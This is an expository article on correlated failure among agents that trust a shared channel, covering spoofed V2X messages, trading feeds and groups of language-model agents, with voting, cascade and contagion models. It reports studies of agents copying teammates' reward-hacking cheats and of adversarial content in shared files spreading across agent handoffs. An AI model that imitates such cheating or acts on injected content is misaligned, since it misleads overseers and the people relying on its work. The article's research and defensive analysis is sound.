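# Correlated failure among AI agents that trust a shared information channel

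## How one false message can make many agents fail

Correlated failure occurs when several agents fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent. For example, six automated vehicles on a motorway each receive a radio message that falsely reports an accident just ahead. All six brake hard, and cars behind them without radios brake too because the cars in front have slowed. None of the six has malfunctioned, since each responds to the warning as its designers intended, but the single false message causes six errors at once.

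*Securing Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communication Platforms* (2020) describes the threat in general terms: a malicious vehicle reports a traffic jam or an accident that does not exist, and other vehicles slow down or change route. However, not every vehicle that receives a false warning may react to it. In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) simulated traffic in which 150 vehicles could react to messages. In two runs that included fabricated emergency-braking warnings, those warnings led to only five and two braking requests. The simulated braking application first assesses whether an event is relevant to the receiving vehicle, so a vehicle can receive a warning without braking.

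An *agent* is a system that takes in information and acts on it without waiting for a person, such as an automated vehicle, a trading program, or a language model with tools. A *shared channel* is any source that several agents read and act on, such as a radio broadcast, a price feed, a group chat or a common file. An agent *trusts* a channel if it acts on what arrives there without first checking it against something else. A *cascade* is a failure that spreads in steps because some agents act on what other agents have said or done. The six vehicles failed together without a cascade, since each received the false warning directly. A cascade began when the cars behind them braked in response.

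A small calculation shows how much a common source can matter. Take two agents that each fail on about one occasion in a hundred. If their errors were independent, both would fail together about once in 10,000 occasions. Now suppose that both read one source, that the source is false 1% of the time, and that each agent fails 90% of the time when the source is false and 0.1% of the time when it is true. Each agent still fails about once in a hundred occasions, but the two now fail together about 81 times in 10,000. Nobody who tested either agent alone would notice the difference. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, a theoretical study of AI agents that vote on whether to approve an action, use the general form of this relation:

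Cov(F₁, F₂) = E[Cov(F₁, F₂ | Z)] + Cov(E[F₁ | Z], E[F₂ | Z])

F₁ and F₂ equal 1 if the respective agent fails and 0 otherwise, and Z equals 1 if the shared source is false. The first term on the right measures the dependence that remains once the state of the source is known, which is zero in the example. The second term measures the dependence that arises because a false source raises both agents' chances of failing, and it accounts for the whole excess in the example.

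### What agents read, and why they rely on it

Most of the evidence on such failures comes from V2X, automated trading, and groups of language-model agents.

V2X (vehicle-to-everything) is radio communication among vehicles and roadside equipment. Vehicles broadcast their position, speed and heading, share what their sensors have detected, and warn of hazards; roadside units broadcast the state of traffic lights. An automated vehicle uses these messages, along with data from its own cameras and radar, to adjust its speed or route. The purpose is to extend its view past obstructions or through bad weather. In simulated tests at junctions, *VAST* (2026) found that the collision rate fell from 78% to 40% when automated-driving software received V2X data about hidden cars and pedestrians in addition to its camera and laser-scanner data. A vehicle most needs V2X data about things its own sensors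 cannot detect, so it has little to check those data against.

A trading program reads prices, other traders' orders and sometimes news, and buys or sells within fractions of a second. It needs the price feed because nothing else shows it what others will currently pay. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, names algorithmic trading as a contributor to the 2010 "flash crash", which temporarily removed roughly $1 trillion from the value of US shares.

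A language model generates text in response to text. It becomes an agent when software lets it repeatedly plan a step, carry it out with a tool and observe the outcome. Groups of agents read one another's messages, shared files and web pages, and they write code, submit requests or make purchases based on what they read. A shared channel lets them divide the work and build on one another's results.

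How much AI agents gain from sharing a channel is less clear than it is for vehicles. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents shared a forum while they searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Using the company's Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the group also processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the parts of the code that the separate agents were limited to. Within those parts, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws for the same amount of processing. The advantage of the forum was that agents could specialise, build tools and move to wherever flaws were easiest to find.

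Language-model agents tend to believe what they read on shared channels because most applications test them on following instructions, and they have had limited exposure to senders who mean to exploit them. Anthropic measured the effect with a listener agent that had to choose routes using only the reports of four informants, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody told the listener that any source might be unreliable. As that rate increased, accuracy fell to 0.62 for the weaker Sonnet models and held near 0.85 for Mythos 5. Default trust therefore varies considerably between models, and the newer models tested were more discerning.

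### Three routes from one falsehood to many failures

The simplest route is *shared reading*, in which many agents take in the same false item directly, as the six vehicles did. The agents need not communicate or even know of each other. He and Yu give an example from computer operations, in which an organisation requires three of five AI reviewers to approve a risky change. Three reviewers approve it after consulting the same out-of-date monitoring data, so all three approvals rest on one source. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) concludes that adding agents does not automatically improve reliability, and proposes that a system should stop when its agents repeatedly depend on one source.

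In *repetition*, one agent reads or invents the falsehood and states it to others. Reid and colleagues call the result a cascading reliability failure, in which an agent accepts another's erroneous output as valid input and the consequences often broaden at each step. They say this is more likely when agents pass on free-form prose, which leaves many ways for an error to look acceptable; when they run on the same underlying model and so have the same blind spots; and when no step compares the final result with the original task. Repetition also hides where a claim came from. If two agents tell a third the same thing, both may be repeating a single mistake, and language models have some tendency to move towards an apparent consensus whether or not it is correct.

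An agent *adopts* a claim when it uses the claim as a premise for what it says or does, rather than merely receiving or mentioning it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which adversarial content in shared files reached 60–80% of agents over up to eight handoffs. That figure is the share of agents the content reached, and the share that then acted on it could be lower.

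The remaining route is *reaction*. Agents respond to what other agents do, so even accurate reports of those actions can spread the error. Gaber and colleagues recorded a vehicle that moved off because of a false report and then truthfully reported its own movement, which caused a second vehicle to move. An inspector who checked every message the second vehicle had used in that interval would have found nothing false.

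Language-model agents can also copy bad behaviour from a shared record. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave teams of agents a shared record of their teammates' submissions and studied cheating, which meant submitting work that passed an automated check without doing the task. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The record was accurate, because the teammate really had submitted the cheat. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents copy actions they can see, but only indirect evidence that false beliefs spread the same way.

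One incident can involve all three. Several trading programs read a false headline and sell. The price falls, and programs that read no news sell because the price has fallen. Meanwhile, a language-model agent summarises the headline for other agents, which accept the claim without having seen the original. Deleting the headline at this point would not correct the summaries or reverse the fall in price.

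Reid and colleagues divide propagation in a similar way for agents on open networks, where no single organisation governs every participant. *Infrastructural* propagation runs through things many agents depend on, such as a public registry of software tools or a dataset used to train models. *Social* propagation exploits an agent's default trust in another agent's output. *Signal-based* propagation runs through market prices, reputation scores and other observable signals that many agents act on independently. Each agent's action becomes part of the signal that the next one reads.

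These categories roughly match shared reading, repetition and reaction, but the boundaries differ. Infrastructural propagation includes faulty tools and contaminated training data, which an agent runs or inherits rather than reads. Social propagation covers requests as well as claims. The signal-based category includes both the moment when many agents first read the same price and the reactions that follow. In this report's terms, that first moment is shared reading.

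The same report describes a related failure that involves no false messages. One insurer makes a small, genuine price cut, and a large population of shopping agents switches to it at once. The insurer raises its price to cope with the demand, and the agents all move to the next-cheapest seller, which then raises its price too. Agents moving together, in a market or elsewhere, is therefore not by itself evidence that anyone deceived them.

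### Spoofing, honest error and digital signatures

Spoofing means sending false information that appears to come from a legitimate source or to describe a real event. Faulty equipment can produce the same false information without an attacker. In *LAST-V2X*, a method for testing vehicle-to-everything (V2X) applications in simulation, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give several examples: a vehicle broadcasts the wrong position, a map message assigns a lane to the wrong traffic signal, or a controller keeps broadcasting green after the light has turned red because its data have frozen.

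A receiver can catch some faults by computing a message's age, the current time minus its timestamp. If messages are late or missing, the age of the latest one grows, and the application can switch to more cautious behaviour. Wu and colleagues contrast late or missing messages with information that is "fresh-but-wrong". If a signal controller freezes but its messages still carry current timestamps, they pass the age test, and every equipped car approaching the junction receives the same wrong colour.

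Agents that receive the same false message may fail alike whether it came from an attack or a fault, because they process only its content, and similar software produces similar results from identical content. Language-model agents can be surprisingly uniform. When Anthropic started 30 agents on one programming project at the same time, 18 of them independently gave their working version of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the Gradient Institute, treats the shared weaknesses of similar models as a separate failure mode from cascades. The two can compound, since a false message does more damage when every agent that reads it has the same weakness for it.

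Intent still makes some difference. An attacker can choose when and where a falsehood will do the most harm, and can shape it to pass the receivers' checks. A fault does these things only by chance, but it may last longer if nobody is looking for it.

Digital signatures are the usual protection against impostors. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short piece of data, the signature, from the message and attaches it. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the message came from someone who holds the secret key and that nobody has altered it since. This check does not show that the message is true. An authorised vehicle with a broken sensor can send a wrong position with a valid signature, and Gaber and colleagues note that an authorised but malicious sender can still report false speeds or invented events. An intruder who controls a genuine account has much the same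 power. In 2013, hackers posted a false report of explosions at the White House from the Associated Press's own Twitter account.

Signatures do not show whether a message's content is correct. V2X researchers use the term *misbehaviour detection* for finding incorrect content in authentic messages (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018, who present *VeReMi*, a public dataset of simulated attacks). Some methods judge the data and others judge the sender's trustworthiness. Language-model agents face the same problem. He and Yu point out that an agent with valid credentials can follow every rule of a voting procedure and still approve a harmful action if its premise is wrong. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations sign the logs of their agents' actions, but caution that a signature, which records that the organisation vouched for the entry, does not prove that the action took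 place.

A vehicle that receives a hazard warning can only partly identify the sender. To protect drivers' privacy, European standards require a vehicle to send hazard warnings under a different pseudonym from the one on its routine position messages, so that nobody can link the two. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) describes how this affects a car when the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The car receives an authentic emergency-braking warning, but it cannot tell from the pseudonym whether the warning came from the vehicle directly in front or from one in another lane. It can use the sender's position, which is included in the warning, to decide whether to brake, but that position is another claim by the sender that the signature does not prove.

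## What mathematical models predict

An agent that cannot check a claim itself can still look at what other agents conclude or do, but how much it learns depends on where those agents got their information. Voting theory, economics and epidemiology each model a different way a group can fail together.

### Majority voting with a shared source

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group that votes on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer. He assumed that each voter does better than chance and that voters err independently. A majority of equally able voters is then more reliable than any one of them, and its chance of error falls towards zero as the group grows. If each agent errs 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong only when at least two err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%. With eleven agents, at least six must err, which has a probability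 of about 1.2%.

Now add a source that all the agents read. It is false 10% of the time, and whenever it is false every agent follows it and errs. When it is true, each agent still errs independently 20% of the time, perhaps by misreading it. Let z be the chance that the source is false and Mₙ the error rate of an independent majority of n agents:

group error = z + (1 − z) × Mₙ

This gives a group error rate of 19.4% for three agents and 11.0% for eleven. Adding agents reduces Mₙ but does not change z, so the error rate cannot fall below 10%.

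Part of the increase arises because the source raises each agent's error rate from 20% to 28%. The last column of the table removes that effect by lowering the agents' independent error rate until each agent's total error rate is again 20%.

| Agents voting | Independent errors | Shared source added | Shared source, each agent's total error held at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 19.4% | 13.1% |
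| 11 | 1.2% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| No limit | 0% | 10% | 10% |

With eleven voters, the group in the last column errs more than eight times as often as the independent group, although its members are each just as accurate. The shared source also raises the error rate under a stricter rule. Suppose a risky action needs the approval of all three reviewers, each of whom wrongly approves 20% of the time. Independent reviewers would all approve wrongly in 0.8% of cases, but with the shared source added, they do so in 10.7%.

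The 10% floor is an instance of a theorem in Dietrich and List's *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (2002). Jurors all see the same evidence, though they may interpret it differently, so their votes are independent only once the evidence is fixed. In the model, each juror has a probability above one half of reaching the best possible interpretation of the evidence. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to reach that interpretation, so its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Their example of misleading evidence is an innocent person's hair that the wind carries to a crime scene.

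Adding agents to a majority vote makes the result follow their shared evidence more reliably, which does harm when that evidence is false. If each agent independently has an 80% chance of accepting a false source, a majority vote among three agents accepts it about 90% of the time, and a vote among eleven accepts it about 99% of the time.

The floor depends on how many agents follow the source. Suppose that when the source is false, each agent independently follows it with probability f and otherwise errs 20% of the time, as before. Each agent then errs with probability 0.2 + 0.8f, which is below one half when f is below 0.375. In that range, a large enough group voting by majority almost always reaches the right answer even when the source is false. Above 0.375, each added agent makes the group more likely to be wrong. A falsehood that reaches every agent but is followed by only a third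 of them therefore does not defeat a large majority vote.

Other patterns of dependence are less damaging than a source that everyone follows. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) proves that a suitable voting rule still converges on the right answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. Voters who influence one another through a social network can meet this condition if the network is not too richly connected, and voters who deliberate can meet it if none of them is too influential. A source that everyone follows violates it. In the example above, the covariance between any two agents' errors is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8², or about 0.058, however many agents there are. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) proves that when jurors' votes are positively correlated, enlarging a small jury can make it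 less reliable until it passes a certain size.

Language models can share errors without sharing a message, because they find the same cases hard. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether evidence supported a claim, a mathematical solution was correct, a program worked, or an answer was true. In the simplest version of their theory, each agent's judgement combines a component common to all agents with one of its own. If a is the accuracy of a single agent and c the correlation between agents' underlying judgements, the error rate of an unlimited majority is

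floor = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a) / √c)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. Between openly available models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6. For agents that err 20% of the time, that implies a floor of about 14%, so a very large committee would remove less than a third of one agent's error. Across the middle nine-tenths of the correlations they measured, between 21% and 90% of the single-agent error would remain. Repeated runs of one model were close to copies of each other, with a median correlation of 1.00, and a vote among three such runs brought almost no benefit.

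These floors are extrapolations, since Li and Hai studied committees of three to nine members and the formula assumes identical agents. They also tested a fuller version of the theory that uses the measured correlation of every pair of agents. When they estimated it on half of the items, it accounted for 97% of the variation in committees' losses on the other half, compared with 84% for a version that assumed independence.

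In two benchmark studies, panels of models did little or no better than their best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some of the shortfall may come from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models that grade answers, largely avoids this problem by drawing its panels from the five best judges. Its best panel of three scored 89.61%, only 0.06 percentage points above the best judge alone.

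Byzantine agreement and trimmed averages tolerate only a set number of faulty participants, so they can fail when one false source misleads more participants than that.

### Informational cascades

Unlike people who vote simultaneously, agents that act one after another can see earlier choices, but often not the reasons for them. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that perfectly rational agents in this position can ignore their own evidence.

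In the simplest example, people decide in a fixed order whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be a good or a bad choice. Each person receives a private signal that is right with probability h, which is greater than one half. Each also sees all the earlier decisions, but not the earlier signals. Anyone who finds the odds even tosses a coin.

The first agent follows its signal, so its choice reveals what the signal was. If the second agent's signal agrees with that choice, it makes the same choice. If the signal disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel and the second agent chooses at random.

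Suppose that both have adopted, and that the third agent's signal is unfavourable. The first adoption must reflect a favourable signal, which cancels the third agent's own. The second adoption is weaker evidence, because it might have followed from an unfavourable signal and a coin toss, but it still points towards adopting. More exactly, if adopting is right, the chance of two adoptions in a row is h × [h + (1 − h)/2], or h(1 + h)/2. If adopting is wrong, the chance is (1 − h)(2 − h)/2. The third agent multiplies the ratio of these two numbers by (1 − h)/h to take account of its own signal, and obtains

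odds that adopting is right = (1 + h) / (2 − h)

These odds exceed 1 whenever h exceeds one half, so the third agent adopts against its own evidence. If signals are right 70% of the time, adopting has a 57% chance of being correct, given the agent's information.

The third agent would have adopted with either signal, so the fourth learns nothing from that choice. The fourth agent is therefore in the same position as the third and makes the same choice, as does every agent after it. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an *informational cascade*. The term is narrower than "cascade" in general because it applies only once an agent's action no longer depends on its private signal.

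With signals that are right 70% of the time, the first two agents both choose correctly in 59.5% of sequences and both choose wrongly in 19.5%. In the other 21% they split, their choices cancel out, and the third agent is in the same position as the first. So 24.7% of sequences (0.195/0.79) settle on the wrong answer. A single agent using only its own signal would be wrong 30% of the time, so a queue of any length improves on one agent by only about five percentage points. If agents could see one another's signals, the majority of the first eleven would be wrong only 7.8% of the time. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten agents is about 0.04%.

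If something makes the first agent choose wrongly and the others treat its choice as an ordinary one, the chance of ending on the wrong answer in the model rises from 24.7% to about 74%. The second agent chooses wrongly 65% of the time, because it does so whenever its signal is wrong and half the time when its signal is right. A second wrong choice immediately starts a wrong cascade. In the other 35% of cases, the process restarts with its usual 24.7% risk.

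Wrong cascades are easy to break, however. A rational observer knows that choices after the second matching one carry no information, so a thousand adoptions are no more persuasive than two, and in both cases the chance that adopting is right is 75%. An agent whose own signal is right 80% of the time will follow that signal. Later agents can learn from its choice, so the cascade can end there. A modest public announcement can also end it. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this fragility to explain why fashions change abruptly.

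Language-model agents differ from these agents in two ways, with opposite effects. They usually exchange text, so they can pass on evidence as well as conclusions, and a group that shares its evidence can correct an early mistake. But the correction depends on each agent knowing the order of events and discounting choices that merely followed others. An agent that counted every endorsement as fresh evidence would grow more confident as a cascade lengthened, making the cascade harder to break with new evidence than the theory predicts.

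### Too much weight on a public signal

The agents in an informational cascade care only about being right. A trader also cares about what other traders believe, because their orders move the price. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) studies agents with both motives and finds that they rely on public information more heavily than its accuracy warrants.

Each agent chooses a number, its action, and tries to keep it close to both an unknown true value and the other agents' actions. The weight it gives to matching the other agents is r, which is between 0 and 1. Each agent sees a public signal, which everyone sees, and a private signal of its own. Both signals equal the true value plus random noise. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its noise, written p for the public signal and q for the private one.

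An agent that cared only about the truth would weight the two signals by their precision, giving the public one a weight of p/(p + q). An agent that also wants to match others must predict their actions. Private signals are of limited use for this because agents can't see each other's, but they all see the public signal. The agent therefore gives the public signal a weight of more than p/(p + q). The other agents do the same, which gives each of them a further reason to rely on it.

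The exact weight comes from requiring that these choices be consistent. An agent's best action is (1 − r) times its estimate of the true value plus r times its estimate of the average action. Suppose that everyone gives the private signal a weight of k and the public signal the rest. Private noise cancels out over a large population, so the average action equals k times the true value plus (1 − k) times the public signal. Substituting this into the best action and collecting the terms in the private signal gives

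k = q(rk + 1 − r) / (p + q)

Solving for k and subtracting it from 1 gives the weight on the public signal:

weight = p / (p + q(1 − r))

If the signals are equally precise (p = q = 1) and r is 0.5, the weight on the public signal is 2/3, whereas accuracy alone would justify 1/2. A public signal that is wrong by 9 units then moves the average action by 6 units instead of 4.5. If r is 0.9, the weight is about 91%. This happens even when every agent responds sensibly to what it expects the others to do. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) shows the same effect in a broader class of economic models, where a motive to match others makes actions more sensitive to public information and raises aggregate volatility.

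Morris and Shin concluded that a more precise public signal can sometimes leave everyone worse off. Svensson (2005), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply that reuses their title, objected that this happens only in very special circumstances and that the model in general favours transparency. The algebra supports him. If welfare depends on how far actions fall from the truth, as Morris and Shin assume, the average squared error is

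loss = [p + q(1 − r)²] / [p + q(1 − r)]²

Raising p increases this loss only if p is less than q(1 − r)(2r − 1). That expression is never more than q/8, so a small improvement in the public signal can do harm only when private signals are at least eight times as precise. In the example with equal precision, overreaction wastes only a small part of the public signal's benefit. The loss is 0.56, compared with 1 without any public signal and 0.5 if agents weighted their evidence by accuracy alone.

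A public signal is worse than none when its precision, p, is below q(2r − 1), where q is the precision of the private signals. If r is 0.9, the public signal must be at least 80% as precise as the private ones to be worth having. But Svensson is right that an equally precise public signal is always better than none.

Svensson's reply concerns average performance when nobody manipulates the signal and agents know how noisy it is, so it matters less for spoofing than the formula for the weight. Agents give a forged signal the same weight as the genuine one, and the formula therefore determines how far the forgery moves them. A feed can be worth having on average and still produce a large common error when someone falsifies it.

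The model fits markets better than it fits other groups of agents, which have less to gain from acting alike. A self-driving vehicle benefits somewhat from matching the speed of surrounding traffic, but three AI reviewers voting on a change gain nothing from agreeing unless their designers reward agreement.

### Spread through a network

In Morris and Shin's model everyone sees the public signal directly. When agents instead repeat claims to one another, the outcome depends on who reads whom. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, adapted a model of epidemics to this case. It follows a single false claim through a group of language-model agents that exchange messages in rounds, using four quantities:

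- The *adoption probability* sᵢ(t) is the chance that agent i relies on the claim in round t. The average over all agents is the *coverage*.
- *Transmission*, β, is the chance that a message from one agent that has adopted the claim leads a reader to adopt it in the next round.
- *Recovery*, δ, is the chance that an agent drops the claim from one round to the next, whether by checking it, correcting itself or forgetting it.
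- The *connection matrix*, A, records who reads whom. Its entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's messages and 0 if it does not.

The update rule is

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))]

The first term covers agents that had already adopted the claim and keep it. The second covers agents that had not. The product over all the agents that i reads is the chance that none of their messages persuades i, so the square bracket is the chance that at least one does. Multiplying the chances assumes that each message persuades or fails independently of the others.

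While few agents have adopted the claim, the bracket is roughly β times the sum of the neighbours' adoption probabilities. Each round then multiplies the whole pattern of adoption by approximately (1 − δ) + βρ(A). Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the matrix, its largest eigenvalue in absolute size, which measures how strongly the connections amplify something that circulates through them repeatedly. The claim spreads at first if that factor exceeds 1:

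βρ(A) > δ

In a mesh, where every agent reads every other agent, ρ(A) is the number of agents minus one. In a star, where a hub exchanges messages with four agents that do not read each other, ρ(A) is 2.

Suppose one agent in a mesh of four has adopted a false claim, so coverage starts at 25%, and that the transmission probability β is 0.37 and the recovery probability δ is 0.025. After one round, the first agent still holds the claim with probability 0.975 and each of the others has adopted it with probability 0.37, so coverage is (0.975 + 3 × 0.37)/4, or 52%. In the next round, each of those three may hear the claim from any other agent. The probability that each has adopted it rises to 0.69, and coverage reaches 76%. Coverage eventually levels off at about 97%. Stopping the initial growth without changing recovery would require a transmission probability below 0.025/3, or less than 1%.

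The values in this example are those that Xie and colleagues fitted to a mesh of five agents. They ran 20 trials of five rounds for each pattern of connections, with these results:

| Pattern of connections | β | δ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some reverse links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

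The fitted curves follow the observed ones closely, with a typical gap of about four percentage points of coverage for the mesh. This supports the model less than the close match suggests, because the fit adjusts two parameters to only four points on each curve. The "claim" in these trials was also a meaningless random codeword, and an agent counted as affected if its output contained the codeword. The trials therefore measured whether agents repeated a claim rather than whether they adopted it.

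Xie and colleagues also fitted the model to logs of attacks on six software frameworks for building teams of agents, where the false content did bear on the task. The typical gap grew to about 17 points, and β ranged from 0.22 to 0.985. Two frameworks with the same star pattern of connections had β values of 0.22 and 0.47, so the connections alone do not determine how fast a falsehood spreads. A value of β measured in one framework cannot be assumed to hold in another.

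The early-growth condition predicts spread poorly for two reasons. First, it misses one-way chains. A chain has no loops, so ρ(A) is zero and the condition predicts no growth for any value of β, yet the codeword reached 92% coverage because each agent passed it to the next. Second, in networks with loops, recovery was so close to zero that almost any transmission satisfies the condition. Even when Xie and colleagues screened the agents' messages, the fitted values exceeded the threshold, although final coverage was only 4% to 18%. They describe the ratio βρ(A)/δ as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

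The same equations suggest that a falsehood grows fastest in the early rounds if it starts at a well-connected agent, such as the hub of a star network. *A mathematical framework for misinformation propagation in complex networks* (Sur, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) uses a different model, in which messages pick up small random errors at each step. In that model, networks with strong hubs distort information less than regular grids do. The two results are compatible because a hub shortens the paths that messages take. Accurate information has fewer steps at which to degrade, but a falsehood that starts at the hub also has a short path to everyone.

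### Are repeated exposures independent?

The product in the update rule has two testable consequences. Silent agents should make no difference, since only messages that carry the claim enter the product. Each further message should add less than the one before, because it matters only if all the earlier ones have failed.

Xie and colleagues intend β to describe how susceptible the agents are, and A to capture the effect of the connections. The fitted values cast some doubt on this separation, because β was 0.92 in the chain, where each agent reads one other, and 0.37 in the mesh, where each reads four. One possible explanation is that an agent is more likely to overlook a codeword in one of four messages than in the only message it reads.

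Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested the question more directly. They showed a small language model, Mistral 7B, a political post, told it how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post, and asked whether it would do the same. They repeated each combination 200 times. For a post about gun rights, the model shared in 82% of cases when one of three accounts had done so, but at most 1% when two of ten had. If exposures were independent, the model would share at least as often after two accounts had shared as after one. The accounts that had not shared the post evidently made the model less likely to share it.

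The second prediction also fails. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared a post, the model shared it in 20% to 94% of cases, depending on the post. If two exposures lead to sharing at most 1% of the time and each acts independently, 20 exposures should do so at most about 10% of the time. The observed rates are higher, so the messages reinforced one another. The proportion of sharers does not fully explain the model's behavior either, since 2 of 10 and 20 of 100 are the same proportion. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about 30% of them had shared, compared with about 10% for an agent with 152 contacts.

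Baumann and Starnini simulated networks of 1,000 agents and compared the results with predictions from single-agent measurements. Predictions that took account of each agent's number of contacts came close. Predictions that used only the average number of contacts were wrong, and the error was larger when some agents had far more contacts than others. These predictions overestimated the spread of most posts but failed to predict a large cascade of the gun-rights post on a sparse network. Because they were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, no fixed correction to β would remove these errors.

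These agents were instructed to maximise engagement, so they may have shared posts without believing them. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured acceptance of a claim instead. They told two small models how many of ten peers had accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, and asked each model to adopt or decline it. The probability of adoption followed an S-shaped curve: the first few endorsements had little effect, the next few had a large effect, and the last few added little. If each endorsement had an independent chance of persuading the model, the curve would be steepest at the start. Researchers call the S-shaped pattern *complex contagion*, because adoption needs reinforcement from several sources.

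The number of endorsements needed for adoption depended on who gave them. An agent needed 3 endorsements from experts, but more than 9 from unreliable sources, before its chance of adopting a plausible forecast passed one half. Instructions mattered even more. Agents that Banerjee and Moghaddas described as credulous adopted a claim after one endorsement, and those described as hardened never did. The standard instructions told the agent that it tends to accept a claim "if enough trusted peers" do, which comes close to specifying a threshold. The wording may therefore partly explain the S-shape, and both experiments used small models well behind current ones. Together, the experiments are good evidence against assuming independent exposures by default, but they do not establish which rule more capable agents follow.

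If a model treats exposures as independent, any falsehood that enters the four-agent mesh, however weakly, eventually grows to about 97% coverage. If it uses an S-shaped response instead, one dissenting agent usually fails to persuade the others, but a few that agree can persuade the whole group. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's simulations of 30 agents, identical starting conditions near the tipping point led to nearly complete adoption in some runs and very little in others. Claims also spread further when an agent's neighbours were connected to each other, reaching 67% of agents on average, compared with 43% in random networks with the same number of links. This is because connected neighbours supply the repeated endorsements that the S-shaped response requires.

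Banerjee and Moghaddas added agents that held to a claim until the rest of the group accepted it, then removed them one at a time. The whole group still held the claim after the last of these agents was removed. Implausible claims needed the most pressure to take hold, but then persisted just as firmly. In Xie and colleagues' equation, an agent's chance of recovery does not depend on what its neighbours believe. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's simulations, however, agents rarely abandoned a claim while most of their peers still held it, so a correction that reached only one or two agents at a time would have had little effect.

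## Simulations of false messages between vehicles

Xie and colleagues had to estimate from trials how often a message persuades a language-model agent. A connected vehicle, by contrast, usually responds to a message by a fixed rule, such as braking when a vehicle close ahead reports an emergency stop. Researchers can therefore simulate traffic and trace a change of speed to the message that caused it.

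### From a message to a change of speed

European vehicles send position reports, shared sensor data and hazard warnings as separate kinds of message. North American vehicles broadcast a *basic safety message* instead of the position report. In their paper on *VASP*, a platform for simulating false messages, Ansari, Petit and colleagues list the basic safety message's contents, which include the vehicle's position, acceleration, size, steering angle and brake status.

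Two standard applications use rules to decide whether to warn a driver. The emergency-brake application checks, in order, whether a message contains a hard-braking flag, whether the sender is in front, and whether the sender is within a certain distance. If all three hold, it issues a warning. All three tests rely on what the sender reports, so a false message can pass them.

The junction application calculates each approaching vehicle's distance from the junction and arrival time. It issues a warning if another vehicle's distance or arrival time is close to the receiving vehicle's own. Suppose a car is 60 metres from a junction and travelling at 15 metres per second, while a car on the side road is 40 metres away and travelling at 10 metres per second. Both will arrive in 4 seconds, so the application issues a warning. If the car on the side road falsely reports a speed of 5 metres per second,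 it appears to be 8 seconds away and the driver of the first car gets no warning. False messages can also trigger unnecessary warnings.

Gaber and colleagues let three applications control simulated vehicles directly instead of warning a driver. One sets a target speed from the reported position and motion of the vehicle ahead, a second responds to emergency braking, and a third looks for possible collisions at junctions. If they request different speeds, emergency braking has the highest priority and following the vehicle ahead has the lowest. If the requests have equal priority, the vehicle uses the lower speed.

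The vehicle's new movement then appears in the next messages it sends, which other vehicles may act on. Engineers call this a *closed loop*. Datasets made by altering recorded messages have no such loop, because recorded traffic cannot react.

### One hour of false data

The simulated hour of traffic included 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 (20%) were attackers that sent false data. Another 150 vehicles let the applications set their speed. Gaber and colleagues ran the simulation once without false data, once with each of nine kinds of falsification, and once with all nine together. Every run used the same routes and the same random seeds, which determine the simulator's chance events.

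| What the attackers falsified | Reacting vehicles steered by false data | Total collisions | Collisions linked to false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| Position | 11 | 74 | 1 |
| Speed | 46 | 105 | 17 |
| Acceleration | 52 | 62 | 3 |
| Heading and turning rate | 34 | 75 | 0 |
| Vehicle size | 49 | 66 | 0 |
| Replayed or outdated data | 58 | 61 | 0 |
| Message rate (flooding) | 69 | 65 | 0 |
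| Identity, including invented vehicles | 48 | 76 | 7 |
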